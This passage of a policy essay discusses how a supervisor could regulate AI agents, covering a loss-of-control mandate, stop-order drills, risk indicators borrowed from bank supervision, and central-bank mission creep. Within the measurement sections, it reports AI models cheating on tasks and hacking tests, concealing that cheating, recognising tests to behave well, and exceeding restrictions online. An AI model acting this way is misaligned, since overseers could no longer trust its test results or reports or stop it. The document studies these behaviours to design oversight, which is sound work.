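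The difficulty is smaller if the law refers to people's ability to control an agent instead of the agent's motives. An inspector can find that a car's brakes don't work without waiting for a crash. Similarly, an operator can try to stop an agent, change its task or take away its permissions, and record whether this works and how long it takes. But an agent that recognises a test might behave well in it and differently in an emergency, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

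#### It is speculation

Experts disagree about whether anyone will ever face an AI system that nobody can stop. A duty to prevent this would burden companies now, and might force one to delay a useful product because of an event that never happens. This is a good argument against giving a supervisor drastic powers based on a hypothetical scenario. It is a weaker argument against naming the harm in law, because some of it is no longer speculative. Anthropic's models had already gone past restrictions on real websites by the time the company published its October report, though how much worse such behaviour could become is still speculative.

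Waiting for damage would also keep the supervisor from learning how often agents evade control. Suppose agents evade their operators' control 100 times in a year, and each evasion has a one in 1,000 chance of hurting somebody. The chance that nobody gets hurt all year is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so under a rule that requires an injury, the supervisor would most likely hear of none of the evasions. It would take about 700 evasions before a report became more likely than not. These numbers are invented, but a supervisor that learned about harmless evasions could start to estimate the real ones.

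*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) looks for warning signs under the heading "indications and warning". The term comes from military intelligence, where it refers to signs that an attack may be coming.

The case for acting early is strongest where the harm would be permanent. A legislature can let the first few reversible mistakes happen, learn from them and pay compensation, but if people permanently lose the ability to stop a system, nobody can apply the lesson. A law triggered by damage would then take effect too late to help. Nagaraj and Lee's result on irreversible harm supports this conclusion, within its assumptions.

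Irreversibility alone does not justify every restriction. Deaths and leaks of medical records are irreversible, yet we don't ban everything that might cause them. An order to stop agents can also do permanent damage if a hospital was relying on them. Irreversibility therefore justifies reporting and investigation even when no damage has occurred, but to order a long or costly shutdown, the supervisor should still have to show how serious the harm could be and why a milder order would not prevent it.

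#### It covers too much

The cases in Anthropic's report show how broad a definition of loss of control becomes when it doesn't require damage. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, an agent that adds a paragraph its user didn't ask for has arguably gone beyond its intended scope. With a billion people using AI, such lapses must happen constantly. A supervisor that had to treat each one as a loss of control would have no time for the serious cases.

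The obvious remedy is to bring back a threshold based on how much harm could follow rather than how much has already occurred. An agent that ignored a stop command while changing a power station's settings would meet the threshold, even if it happened to choose safe settings, but one that ignored the same command while sorting holiday photos would not. Persistence is also relevant, because repeated failure to correct a lapse is evidence that the operator has lost control, whereas a lapse corrected at once is only a fault.

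A mandate that covered gradual disempowerment would be the hardest to keep within limits. If a supervisor had to prevent people from losing influence over the economy, almost any successful product would fall within its remit. Taxes, voting rights and the distribution of income are also matters for an elected legislature. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that legislatures are themselves at risk of depending less on people. That is a fair worry, but an unelected supervisor with power over every act of automation would be poorly suited to protecting people's influence.

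A supervisor could address a smaller part of the problem by checking whether the people who run critical functions can still take decisions back from AI agents. It could ask the hospital to keep enough trained staff to read 80 urgent results an hour, or to have a genuinely separate fallback. Someone would have to check this before the staff have left, but the check wouldn't require predicting how society will develop.

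### A possible clause

A mandate could read: "The supervisor shall protect people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI agents, whether they act alone or together, where losing that ability could seriously harm people or critical functions. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred. A lawful decision to use AI agents is not in itself a loss of control."

The clause describes a state of affairs, as the EU Code does, and leaves the list of reportable events to later rules. The words "singly or together" mean that it covers the shops' agents if they seriously disrupt the supply of essential goods, even though each one has a working off switch. The last sentence excludes ordinary automation from the supervisor's remit, but the words "in itself" mean that the clause can still apply to the hospital, since a series of lawful staffing decisions can leave nobody able to manage without the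 agents.

The clause needs to specify which people it means by "people's ability." Naming the owner or developer is usually enough for a single agent, but no private party can stop 10,000 agents with 10,000 owners. People can control such a group only if a public authority has the power to halt it. A legislature that adopted this clause without giving the supervisor that power would be asking it to protect an ability that didn't exist.

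A single switch that stops every agent would be a bad way to maintain human control, because an official could cause a nationwide outage by mistake and an attacker who gained access could cause one deliberately. It would be safer to let the supervisor order particular groups of agents to stop, by task or by shared model, with operators checking that the order is genuine and carrying it out. This is slower than a switch. No order from a supervisor will arrive in time to stop agents that can do irreversible damage within seconds, so the operator has to make sure from the start that they cannot take the dangerous action.

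## Indicators and tolerances for the stability of an agent ecosystem

A supervisor can't tell how close harm is from a mandate that describes it only as "serious" or "significant". The supervisor also needs indicators, which measure how danger is building up, and tolerances, which set how much disruption the public will accept. Financial authorities have used both for years, with mixed results.

### The credit gap

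After the crisis of 2007–08, regulators wanted banks to build up extra capital during credit booms, so they needed a way to tell a boom from ordinary growth. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) provides one. (The Committee sets international standards for bank supervision.) A country divides total credit to households and businesses by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap. A simple rule then converts the gap into a suggested buffer, expressed as a share of banks' risk-weighted assets:

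- if the gap is 2 or less, the buffer is zero;
- if the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8;
- if the gap is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

In the first quarter of 2006, British credit was 134.3% of GDP, 6.2 percentage points above its trend of 128.1%. For that gap, the rule gives a buffer of about 1.3%. The gap had first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis, and it reached 10 two years later. Nobody was using the rule at the time, but it would have given British banks a reasonable warning.

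The credit-to-GDP gap would have been a poor guide to when banks could use the buffer. It kept rising after the crisis began, from 14 in late 2007 to almost 24 in early 2009, because credit was still growing and GDP had started to fall. An authority that followed the rule mechanically would have made banks hold the full buffer just when they needed to use it. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to use their judgement about releasing the buffer.

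The guidance gives the gap before 24 banking crises in different countries, and in 19 of them it averaged more than 2 in the preceding year. This record slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because the Committee chose the thresholds knowing about those same crises. The worst misses were Germany in 2007 and Japan in 2008, where the gap was well below zero. The Committee classes both as crises that came from exposures abroad, which a measure of domestic borrowing cannot show. An agent supervisor that measured only its own country's providers could also miss risks from abroad.

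The Committee also considered bank losses as an indicator but rejected them because losses are low in every good period, including dangerous booms. Likewise, a year can have few logged AI incidents whether or not risks are building.

Economists have criticised the gap on other grounds. Quast (2022) found that estimates of the gap for 43 countries keep changing even when the underlying data don't, so an authority may later learn that it acted on a wrong estimate. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability.

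In practice, authorities often disregard the number. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities do not follow the Basel guide when they set their buffers, although following it would have built up enough capital before 2008 to cover €240 billion of state support for banks. Britain's gap was −17.9 at the end of 2024, according to the Bank of England's *FPC core indicators* (2025), so the Basel rule would require no buffer. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee nevertheless kept the buffer at 2%, which it regards as neutral, so that banks could absorb unexpected shocks.

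The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) repeats that the credit-to-GDP gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". Authorities must calculate and publish the gap and explain what information they used, but they need not follow it when setting the buffer. An agent supervisor could work under the same rules, which would at least let outsiders see when it has departed from its own indicators.

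### What the other indicators showed in 2006

The Financial Policy Committee looks at the gap alongside a dozen other core indicators when it sets the buffer. The Bank of England publishes each indicator's average for 2006, the last year before the crisis, next to its longer-run average (some series start after 1987).

| | Average to 2006 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Banks' own capital as a share of their assets | 4.9% | 4.0% |
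| Banks' loans as a share of deposits | 111% | 123% |
| Expected swings in US share prices (the VIX index) | 19.1 | 12.8 |
| Yearly cost of insuring £10,000 of a big UK bank's debt | £13 | £8 |

The first three rows pointed to danger. The last two are based on market prices, and because investors were calm, they looked most reassuring shortly before the crash. The Bank of England also had to revise some of its indicators in December 2020, according to a note added to *The Financial Policy Committee's powers to supplement capital requirements* (2014). That is a good reason to keep such lists out of a statute.

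Economists have also tried to measure how much each bank adds to the danger. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier's CoVaR starts from value at risk, the loss that an investor exceeds only in, say, the worst 5% of weeks. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one bank is in a given condition. The bank's contribution is the difference that its distress makes:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank is in distress − CoVaR when the bank is in its normal state

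If the system's value at risk is 4% when the bank is in its normal state and 9% when the bank is in distress, ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. In 2016, Adrian and Brunnermeier reported that a forward-looking version, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of banks' ΔCoVaR during the crisis. The measure does not prove that a bank causes the system's losses, since one outside shock may hit both.

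SRISK, from Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − L)

Here k is the share of its assets that the bank should fund with capital (often 8%), equity is the bank's stock-market value, and L is the fraction of that value the bank would lose in the fall. With k at 8%, a bank with £900 billion of debt and £60 billion of equity, whose equity would lose half its value, has an SRISK of £72 billion − £27.6 billion, or £44.4 billion. Brownlees and Engle found that Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were already among the top contributors to systemic risk in early 2005, though the ranking did not show when either would fail.

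Agents have no share price, so neither formula applies directly. A supervisor can still use the idea behind CoVaR and ask how much more likely other agents are to fail when one provider's agents fail.

### Five measurements for agents

No equivalent of the credit gap exists for agents, but a supervisor could start with five indicators. Most of the data already exist but are scattered among companies.

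| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider concentration | The model, cloud and fallback behind each agent in a critical function | Vendors and model developers; users often don't know |
| Shared failures | Dates and times of outages and wrong actions | Providers and operators, each for its own agents |
| Spread | Which agents contacted which, and what they did as a result | Owners, marketplaces and messaging platforms |
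| Time to restore service | When a function stopped and when it worked properly again | Providers know when the model came back, users when the work did |
| Stopping | Results of stop orders, in drills and emergencies | Operators and developers; for open-weight models, usually only operators |

#### Provider concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. If three model providers run 50, 30 and 20% of the agents, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Five providers with equal shares give 5 × 400 = 2,000, and a single provider gives the maximum of 10,000.

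Each layer of the supply chain needs its own index. If all five model providers have equal market shares but rent computers from one cloud company, the model layer still scores 2,000 but the cloud layer scores 10,000. Their average, 6,000, describes neither layer, so the supervisor should pay most attention to the most concentrated one.

The index also assumes, in effect, that providers fail independently. If any two providers' failures have the same correlation, a supervisor can adjust for it:

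adjusted index = index + (10,000 − index) × correlation

With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, five equal providers score 2,000 + 8,000 × 0.3 = 4,400, which is worse than three unequal providers that fail independently. The most capable models tend to make similar mistakes, so the adjustment could matter a good deal.

The supervisor should also calculate a separate index of model shares for each critical function, because an index for the whole economy would barely reflect a model's dominance in one function. For example, a model that runs 2% of all agents might run 90% of those that alert doctors to dangerous test results.

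#### Shared failures

The supervisor can divide the number of hours in which two providers are both down by the number expected if their faults were unrelated. For two providers that are each down 1% of the time, that expected number is less than one a year. A single shared outage of four hours would make the ratio about 4.6, so a high ratio in one year of data is weak evidence that their faults are related.

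Wrong actions are harder to count than outages, but public test results are improving. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives other results from the same benchmark, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

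In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on a harmless task matters mostly as a sign of something worse. There is some evidence for this view. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study in August found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether a model's cheating is spread across them or concentrated in a few, which is what a stability supervisor most needs to know. A model that scores 4% might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or it might always cheat in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, every agent built on it would cheat at the same time whenever that kind of task came up. The supervisor would need results for each scenario and would need to know whether rival models cheat in the same ones. It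 would also have to record the exact model, because Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

#### Spread between agents

Estimating the reproduction number, R, requires contact counts and success rates, and neither is available for real agents. Gray Swan's public contest in November, in which people tried to make 24 models break their rules, gives a rough idea of success rates. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If those rates held between agents and each compromised agent contacted 40 others, R would be 0.12 for the most resistant model and about 4.6 for the least resistant.

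Messages between agents differ from human attacks, so these values of R are little more than an exercise. But they do suggest that people's choice of models could determine whether an outbreak dies out. The supervisor would need contact records from owners to replace the guesswork.

#### Time to restore service

It is better to measure how often each critical function exceeded its impact tolerance, together with the longest interruption, than to average the length of outages, because averages are misleading. If a provider has nine outages of 20 minutes and one of 15 hours, the average is 108 minutes and the median is 20, and neither describes the 15-hour outage that did the damage.

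The measured disruption should end when the function works properly again, which may be long after the model comes back. If agents kept running but did the wrong thing, the disruption should start with the first wrong action, even if nobody noticed for a week.

#### Stopping agents

The speed and reliability with which agents obey a stop order need separate measurements. In an ecosystem of 10,000 agents that each take ten actions a minute, 99% might stop one minute after the order while the other 100 continue for a full hour. The agents would take 100,000 actions in the first minute, and the remaining 100 would take another 59,000 after that. This 1% would therefore account for more than a third of all actions after the order, which a report that "99% stopped within a minute" would not show.

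Establishing reliability takes many tests. If 300 stop orders all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes in a row. The tests would have to include agents in the middle of difficult work, since stopping an idle agent proves little.

### Five alarms in six are false

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if the trouble it warns of is rare. Suppose one quarter in 40 is troubled, and an indicator gives an alarm in 80% of troubled quarters and 10% of calm ones. (The 80% is close to the credit gap's 19 out of 24.) Over 400 quarters, it would give 8 alarms in the 10 troubled quarters and 39 in the 390 calm ones. Only 8 of the 47 alarms, or about 17%, would be right.

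If false alarms occurred in only 1% of calm quarters, about two-thirds of alarms would be correct, but few indicators are that precise. The supervisor could also wait until two indicators agree. If their errors were independent, 62% of the joint alarms would be correct, but the supervisor would miss more than a third of the troubled quarters. The errors are also unlikely to be independent when both indicators rely on the same companies' logs. Nagaraj and Lee describe a "detection floor" of this kind, a limit that adding more monitors does not remove.

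An alarm that is right 17% of the time is still worth having. It raises the estimated chance of trouble from 2.5% to 17%, compared with about 0.6% in a quarter without an alarm. That is enough to justify asking companies for data or ordering a drill, but it justifies a shutdown only if the damage the shutdown would prevent, if the alarm is right, is at least six times its cost.

For agents, the 80% and the 10% would be guesses. The Basel Committee could look back at decades of crises in many countries, but a new agent supervisor would expect only one troubled quarter in its first ten years, and one case is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

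### Companies and models that adapt to the test

Once an indicator has consequences, companies will look for easy ways to improve it. A hospital could meet a diversification target by buying a second agent from a vendor that resells the same model. A provider could declare its service restored as soon as customers can log in. An operator that has to report wrong actions could immediately improve its figures by no longer checking for such actions.

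Models can also undermine a measurement by cheating. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that the models passed 41.5% of the exercises under ordinary instructions but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computers. A supervisor that counted only web searches would have overestimated the warnings' effect.

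Kouremetis also shows how much the measured rate of cheating can vary from one auditor to another. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, whereas Dreadnode found it in 37.1% of passes. The tasks and models differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large makes it risky to compare indicators from different auditors.

Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. A supervisor's own tests can also do some harm. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised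 actions online.

A model that can recognise a test is a more serious problem, because its score may depend on how well the test is disguised. Suppose model A would cheat on 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, so it cheats in only 2% of tests overall. Model B recognises no tests and cheats on 4% of tasks, whether real or test. A hospital that chose between them by test score would pick model A, which cheats more often on real tasks. A target based on the score would reward developers whose models are good at spotting tests.

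Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers in training, but a model may still detect that a task looks artificial. The best check is probably to compare test results with audited records of real work. If a model cheats much more often at work than in tests, the supervisor should stop relying on the tests.

### Missing data

Cecchetti and colleagues rank by importance the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk in finance, placing difficulty of monitoring first, ahead of concentration and the use of similar models. The available records on agents support this.

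Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users have reported, mostly where programmers talk to one another. It rates 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The site stresses that the reports are unverified, and an AI model did the sorting. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. A rise in reports could mean only that more people use agents. The collection will also tend to miss incidents whose victims don't post on programming sites, such as a patient whose test result an agent overlooked.

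From March 2027, British financial firms must file supplier reports, which a supervisor could use to calculate provider concentration for payments or insurance. But vendors may not tell banks which models they use, and the requirement covers only finance, so the same calculation for hospitals would need a new survey. Without that data, any single concentration figure for the whole agent economy requires guessing most of the shares.

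Model developers could supply much of the missing data, because every request to a hosted model passes through their systems. They could report how much work each model does in each sector without revealing what the requests contain. Their reports would not cover open-weight models that companies run themselves. As those models improve, companies might switch to them, and developers' figures could then show falling use even though dependence on AI had stayed the same.

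For the first few years, a supervisor should publish its indicators with wide margins of error and attach no automatic consequences to them.

### Which harms can have a tolerance above zero?

The tolerance for outages can be above zero. A tolerance of zero would require services that never fail, and it would forbid the deliberate shutdowns that sometimes prevent worse harm. The same is true of shortages of goods, where a supervisor might accept empty shelves in a tenth of shops for two days, but not in half of them for a week.

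A sensible security tolerance limits how far attacks spread rather than how many occur, because no supervisor can reduce the number of attacks to zero. For R, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises, a limit of 0.5 would be safer than the obvious limit of 1, since an estimate of 0.9 could easily reflect a true value of 1.1. The supervisor could also limit the share of agents in any critical function that a single compromise may reach.

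Loss of control needs more than one tolerance. If an agent that sorts photographs ignores one stop order in 1,000, its owner can delete the copies. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that could poison a city's water. Counting accidents can't confirm that such a risk is zero, because many years can pass without a disaster even if there is a small chance of one each year. Nagaraj and Lee showed that closer monitoring wouldn't reduce the risk if nothing could intercept the action.

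An inspector can review permissions and physical connections to count the agents able to take the dangerous action. The tolerance can be zero, meaning that no agent may change the chemical dosing without a separate, non-agent control. The inspector might overlook a connection, but the permissions and connections are at least there to inspect.

A tolerance of zero should not apply to every irreversible harm. Suppose hospital staff overlook five dangerous test results in 1,000 and an agent overlooks two. Some of the patients whose results the agent misses may die, so a tolerance of zero would ban the agent and leave patients with the staff, who miss more. For harms that strike one person at a time, the supervisor should compare the agent with whatever would replace it. That comparison is not valid if the agent's two misses per 1,000 all happen on the same morning, in every hospital that uses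 the model.

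## How a loosely worded mandate expands

A supervisor whose mandate mentions only "stability" will struggle to refuse work, because people can link almost any cause to stability. Mission creep is the spread of an agency's work to aims that its legislature did not clearly give it. Central banks are the best evidence of how this happens, since many have a broad purpose, a large staff and plenty of critics.

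### Duties that outlast a crisis

Some mandates expand because a legislature orders it, rather than through creep. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) traces how this happened in Britain. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, a separate regulator supervised individual banks. Parliament then gave the Bank of England the job of managing bank failures, moved bank supervision into the Bank and created the Financial Policy Committee. In 2023 it gave the Bank's supervisory arm an objective on competitiveness and growth and a principle about the national net zero emissions target.

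Much of the growth in the Bank's staff, from 1,904 people in 2010 to 5,239 in 2023, came with bank supervision, so it is weak evidence of mandate creep. The list of side duties is better evidence. David Roberts, who chaired the Bank's board, told the peers that the committee supervising banks had about 31 matters to "have regard to". Andrew Bailey, the governor, conceded that staff and policymakers had to spend time on them and that they made policymaking more complicated.

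Emergency tools can outlast a crisis. Under quantitative easing, a central bank creates money to buy bonds, mostly government bonds. The Bank of England's balance sheet grew from about 5% of GDP to about 50% by late 2021. Buying on this scale affects a government's borrowing costs, which brings unelected officials close to decisions about public spending.

In September 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Federal Reserve of "mission creep." In *The Fed's 'Gain of Function' Monetary Policy*, he argued that the Fed had extended its remit into areas that belong to fiscal authorities and so endangered its own independence. He wanted the Fed to have simple tools and a narrow mandate. He also called for an independent review of the whole institution, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Wants Independent Fed Review, Including Monetary Policy* (2025).

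Bessent's point about independence is serious, because voters have more reason to tolerate unelected officials whose job is limited. But bond buying was mainly a new tool for the Fed's old aims of stable prices and high employment, so the Fed could have overused it without taking on a new mission. Levin (2025), in *Bessent's Fed Critique Misses the Big Picture*, objected that Bessent had made the Fed a scapegoat for everything from inequality to unaffordable housing. Six months later, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Bessent chairs as Treasury Secretary, proposed adding economic growth and economic security to its own concerns, so officials seem to object to mandate creep mainly when they dislike the result.

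### Climate change at three central banks

Climate change shows how a long causal chain can widen a stability mandate. A flood can ruin houses, leave their owners unable to repay mortgages and cause losses at banks. A sudden change in energy policy can cut the value of oil companies whose shares insurers hold. Both are plainly risks to the financial system. But someone could argue that a central bank should also steer loans towards green projects, because greener lending would reduce future warming, which would mean fewer floods and safer banks. Accepting that argument would change the central bank's job from protecting banks against climate change to helping prevent it.

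The European Central Bank has gone furthest along this chain. The EU treaties make price stability its primary objective and, "without prejudice" to that, require it to support the Union's general economic policies. The Union's aims include protecting the environment. In October 2022 the bank began to favour companies with better climate records when buying corporate bonds. Isabel Schnabel, a member of its executive board, had argued that markets underprice climate risk, so a central bank that buys in proportion to the market repeats the mistake. Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's Bundesbank, had objected that elected governments should decide which industries to favour. Otmar Issing, the European Central Bank's first chief economist, told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee in 2021 that central banks were "overburdened with objectives". Both sides could cite the treaties, which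 leave open how much support for other policies is enough.

The emphasis of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has changed with the Treasury's yearly letters to it. In March 2020, HM Treasury's *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2020) gave the committee two climate roles: to treat climate change as a risk to stability, and to support a government strategy for steering private money towards clean growth. The Bank had already decided to test the financial system's resilience to climate change, and in 2021 it launched its first climate stress test of banks and insurers.

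In November 2023, HM Treasury's *Financial Policy Committee Remit and Recommendations* (2023) left climate out of its four priorities for financial services but kept it as a risk relevant to stability. According to the campaign group Positive Money (2024), Bailey told the peers three months later that the Bank had tried to "slim down" its climate work. Claeys, Poensgen and colleagues report that the Bank shifted its focus to cyber and operational risks.

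Positive Money protested to Bailey that climate was still within the Committee's core duty, so the new letter gave him no reason to cut climate work. Positive Money was right about the wording, but the Bank had already announced cuts to climate research in March 2023 because of its budget, according to Green Alliance (2024). A new government then restored sustainable finance as a priority in HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024). The Committee's statutory stability objective stayed the same throughout, so ministers' yearly priorities apparently influenced its staffing more than the statute did.

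The Federal Reserve changed its position on the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, without new instruction from Congress. It joined in December 2020 and praised the network as a place to exchange ideas, according to AFP's *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative* (2025). It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) said it left because the network's work had broadened to issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". Yung reports in *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* that the vote to leave was five to none, with two abstentions.

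The Fed's explanation is plausible, and its chair, Jerome Powell, had long insisted that the Fed was not a climate policymaker (Spotlight Nepal, 2025). The timing is also consistent with a wish to avoid a quarrel with the new administration. But the network has mostly produced reports and climate scenarios, according to BusinessWorld's *Global central banks’ green push hits hurdle as Federal Reserve drops out*, so the Fed gave up no power over banks by leaving. The Fed had found good reason both to join the network and to leave it, although its mandate had not changed.

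### Work that ministers hand over

Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, told the peers that politicians seemed to want to push tasks such as environmental standards onto the central bank because such tasks were in the "'too difficult' box, politically". A minister who does this can claim to have acted, does not have to raise a tax or lose a vote, and can share the blame if the effort fails. George Osborne, a former chancellor, warned against turning the yearly letters into "Christmas trees" covered in baubles.

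The Financial Policy Committee's recent work on growing companies shows how a vague request becomes a project. In November 2024, the Treasury asked the Committee to find areas where the financial system could do more for sustainable growth without undermining stability. In April 2025, the Committee decided to concentrate on finance for high-growth firms because they contribute an outsized share of growth and jobs. In November 2025, the chancellor turned the Committee's chosen topic into a ministerial request, asking it in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) to identify ways of supplying long-term capital, particularly to such firms.

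By November 2026 the Committee had found obstacles at three points. Promising firms were not ready for investors, specialist finance did not support them through successive rounds of fundraising, and long-term investors such as pension funds had trouble investing in them. The Committee also identified other useful actions, including some to remove non-financial barriers. The Bank of England describes these actions as "largely outside the FPC's direct policy responsibilities".

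Two years after a general question about growth, the Committee, which was set up to prevent financial crises, was advising on how companies expand. This was lawful, because the Committee must support the government's economic policy, subject to its stability objective, and the Treasury may specify what that policy is. There is also no evidence that the study took attention away from a looming danger.

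The request to help home buyers goes further because it concerns one of the Committee's stability tools. The Committee limits how many mortgages lenders can grant at high multiples of a borrower's income, to keep households from taking on too much debt. It gave lenders more flexibility in 2025. In October 2026, HM Treasury welcomed this in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) and said that the Committee "should target improving access to home ownership", including through this limit, without prejudicing stability. The change may have been sensible on stability grounds alone. But the more aims a limit serves, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the Committee loosened it because the danger had fallen or because ministers wanted more home owners.

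The peers concluded in 2023 that the growing list could distract the Bank from its main objectives, draw it into the government's wider agenda and create conflicts between its aims. They recommended that the Treasury shorten the list. They had little evidence of actual damage. The economist Ricardo Reis saw no "smoking gun" evidence that the wider remit had distracted the Bank, and Donald Kohn said that in ten years on the Financial Policy Committee he never sensed the secondary objective diverting the committee from its main task. Chris Giles of the Financial Times struggled to find any interest-rate decision based on the secondary objective, and took this as a sign that the objective was redundant.

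### Pressure from campaigners and staff

A yearly letter also gives campaigners something to lobby for. Before the 2024 letters, Claeys and colleagues wanted ministers to ask the Bank for a new climate plan and have it consider cheap funding for green lending. On the other side, Net Zero Watch's *Lord Frost calls for Bank of England climate role to go* presented the peers' conclusions as a call to end the Bank's climate remit, although the peers had asked only for a shorter list of side duties.

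Staff can widen an agency's work just by taking an interest in a subject. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, told the peers there was a "significant opportunity cost" when senior officials made speeches about other things. Once a subject has its own team and stress test, some people's careers depend on it. Still, the Bank's cuts to its climate work show that staff don't always get their way.

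### Cyber risk was once new too

Replying to the peers in *Economic Affairs Committee report*, Bailey (2024) argued that the Bank's wider responsibilities reflected the lessons of the financial crisis and that its primary objectives were very clear. Defenders of a flexible mandate can also point to dangers that legislators did not foresee. The examples of systemic risk that Parliament wrote into law in 2012 do not include cyberattacks, but in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability.

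The Committee also expanded its work beyond banks. It worked mostly on them at first, but by March 2020 it had turned to investment funds and insurers as well, and the Treasury asked it to assess the oversight of all non-bank finance. In September 2022, funds that pension schemes had used to make leveraged investments in British government bonds had to sell so fast that the Bank stepped in to buy. A mandate confined to banks would have given the Committee no clear reason to study those funds.

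These examples are persuasive against a fixed list of dangers, but they don't justify everything in the Treasury's letters. The Treasury itself says the purpose of stability is to avoid serious interruptions to payments, to the flow of savings to borrowers and to insurance. A cyberattack is a new way to cause such interruptions, but wider home ownership is a separate aim. Climate policy includes both a threat to stability and a separate aim, since floods could bankrupt insurers, while making Britain a global hub for green finance goes beyond preventing interruptions.

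A new cause can still be too remote to deserve much work. In a letter to the peers, Bailey (2026) described three steps for climate change: establish whether it is relevant to the Bank's objectives, measure its effects, and only then decide how to respond. On damage to nature, which the Treasury has asked the Committee to consider, he said the Bank could look for "material and proximate" risks to UK financial stability. This filter is useful because it is easy to show that a risk is relevant but harder to show that it is large and near. Its weakness is that the agency itself decides which risks meet the test.

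### Four chains from agent stability

Suppose a statute required an agent supervisor to protect "the stability of the agent ecosystem" without defining the phrase. Officials might reason from that mandate to some other policy through steps that each look reasonable, but the conclusion would be less likely to hold than any single step. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, all four hold only about 24% of the time. An official who checked the steps one by one would find each of them likely and could miss that the conclusion is not.

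#### Misinformation

The case for treating agents' false stories as a threat to stability is much stronger when other agents act on the stories than when they only repeat them. The baby milk shortage, for example, would be just as real if the news of the port closure were false. The supervisor could require agents to confirm such news before placing unusually large orders, without deciding what anyone may publish. When agents only repeat false stories, people may stop trusting agents, but that is a weak reason to call the ecosystem unstable. People who rely less on agents that mislead them are behaving sensibly, and the agents in hospitals and payment firms keep working.

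Ministers might still want the supervisor to do more. After an election scandal, for example, it would be the obvious body to ask who had started a rumour, because it would have records of agents' contacts.

#### Employment

Job losses could threaten stability by causing public anger that leads to sabotage or hasty bans, which would stop agents from working. The link between anger and stoppage is weak because people who lose their jobs can vote for higher benefits or new taxes without disabling any agents. A supervisor that slowed automation to prevent a backlash would be making labour policy based on a guess about the public mood. Staffing matters to stability where a critical function needs people to take over from failed agents. The supervisor then needs to know how many trained people are available that day, which may have little to do with how many jobs have been lost.

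#### Competition

The first step of this argument, that having few suppliers leads to shared failures, is strong. The argument is weaker when the supervisor extends it to prices, profits or the survival of small developers, because a model provider can overcharge for a very reliable service, and small providers that share a cloud company can still fail together. A dominant company could also use the argument to defend a merger, by claiming that the merger would give it the spare capacity to prevent outages. The supervisor can test that claim, but the competition authority should decide whether the merger would harm customers in other ways.

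#### Industrial policy

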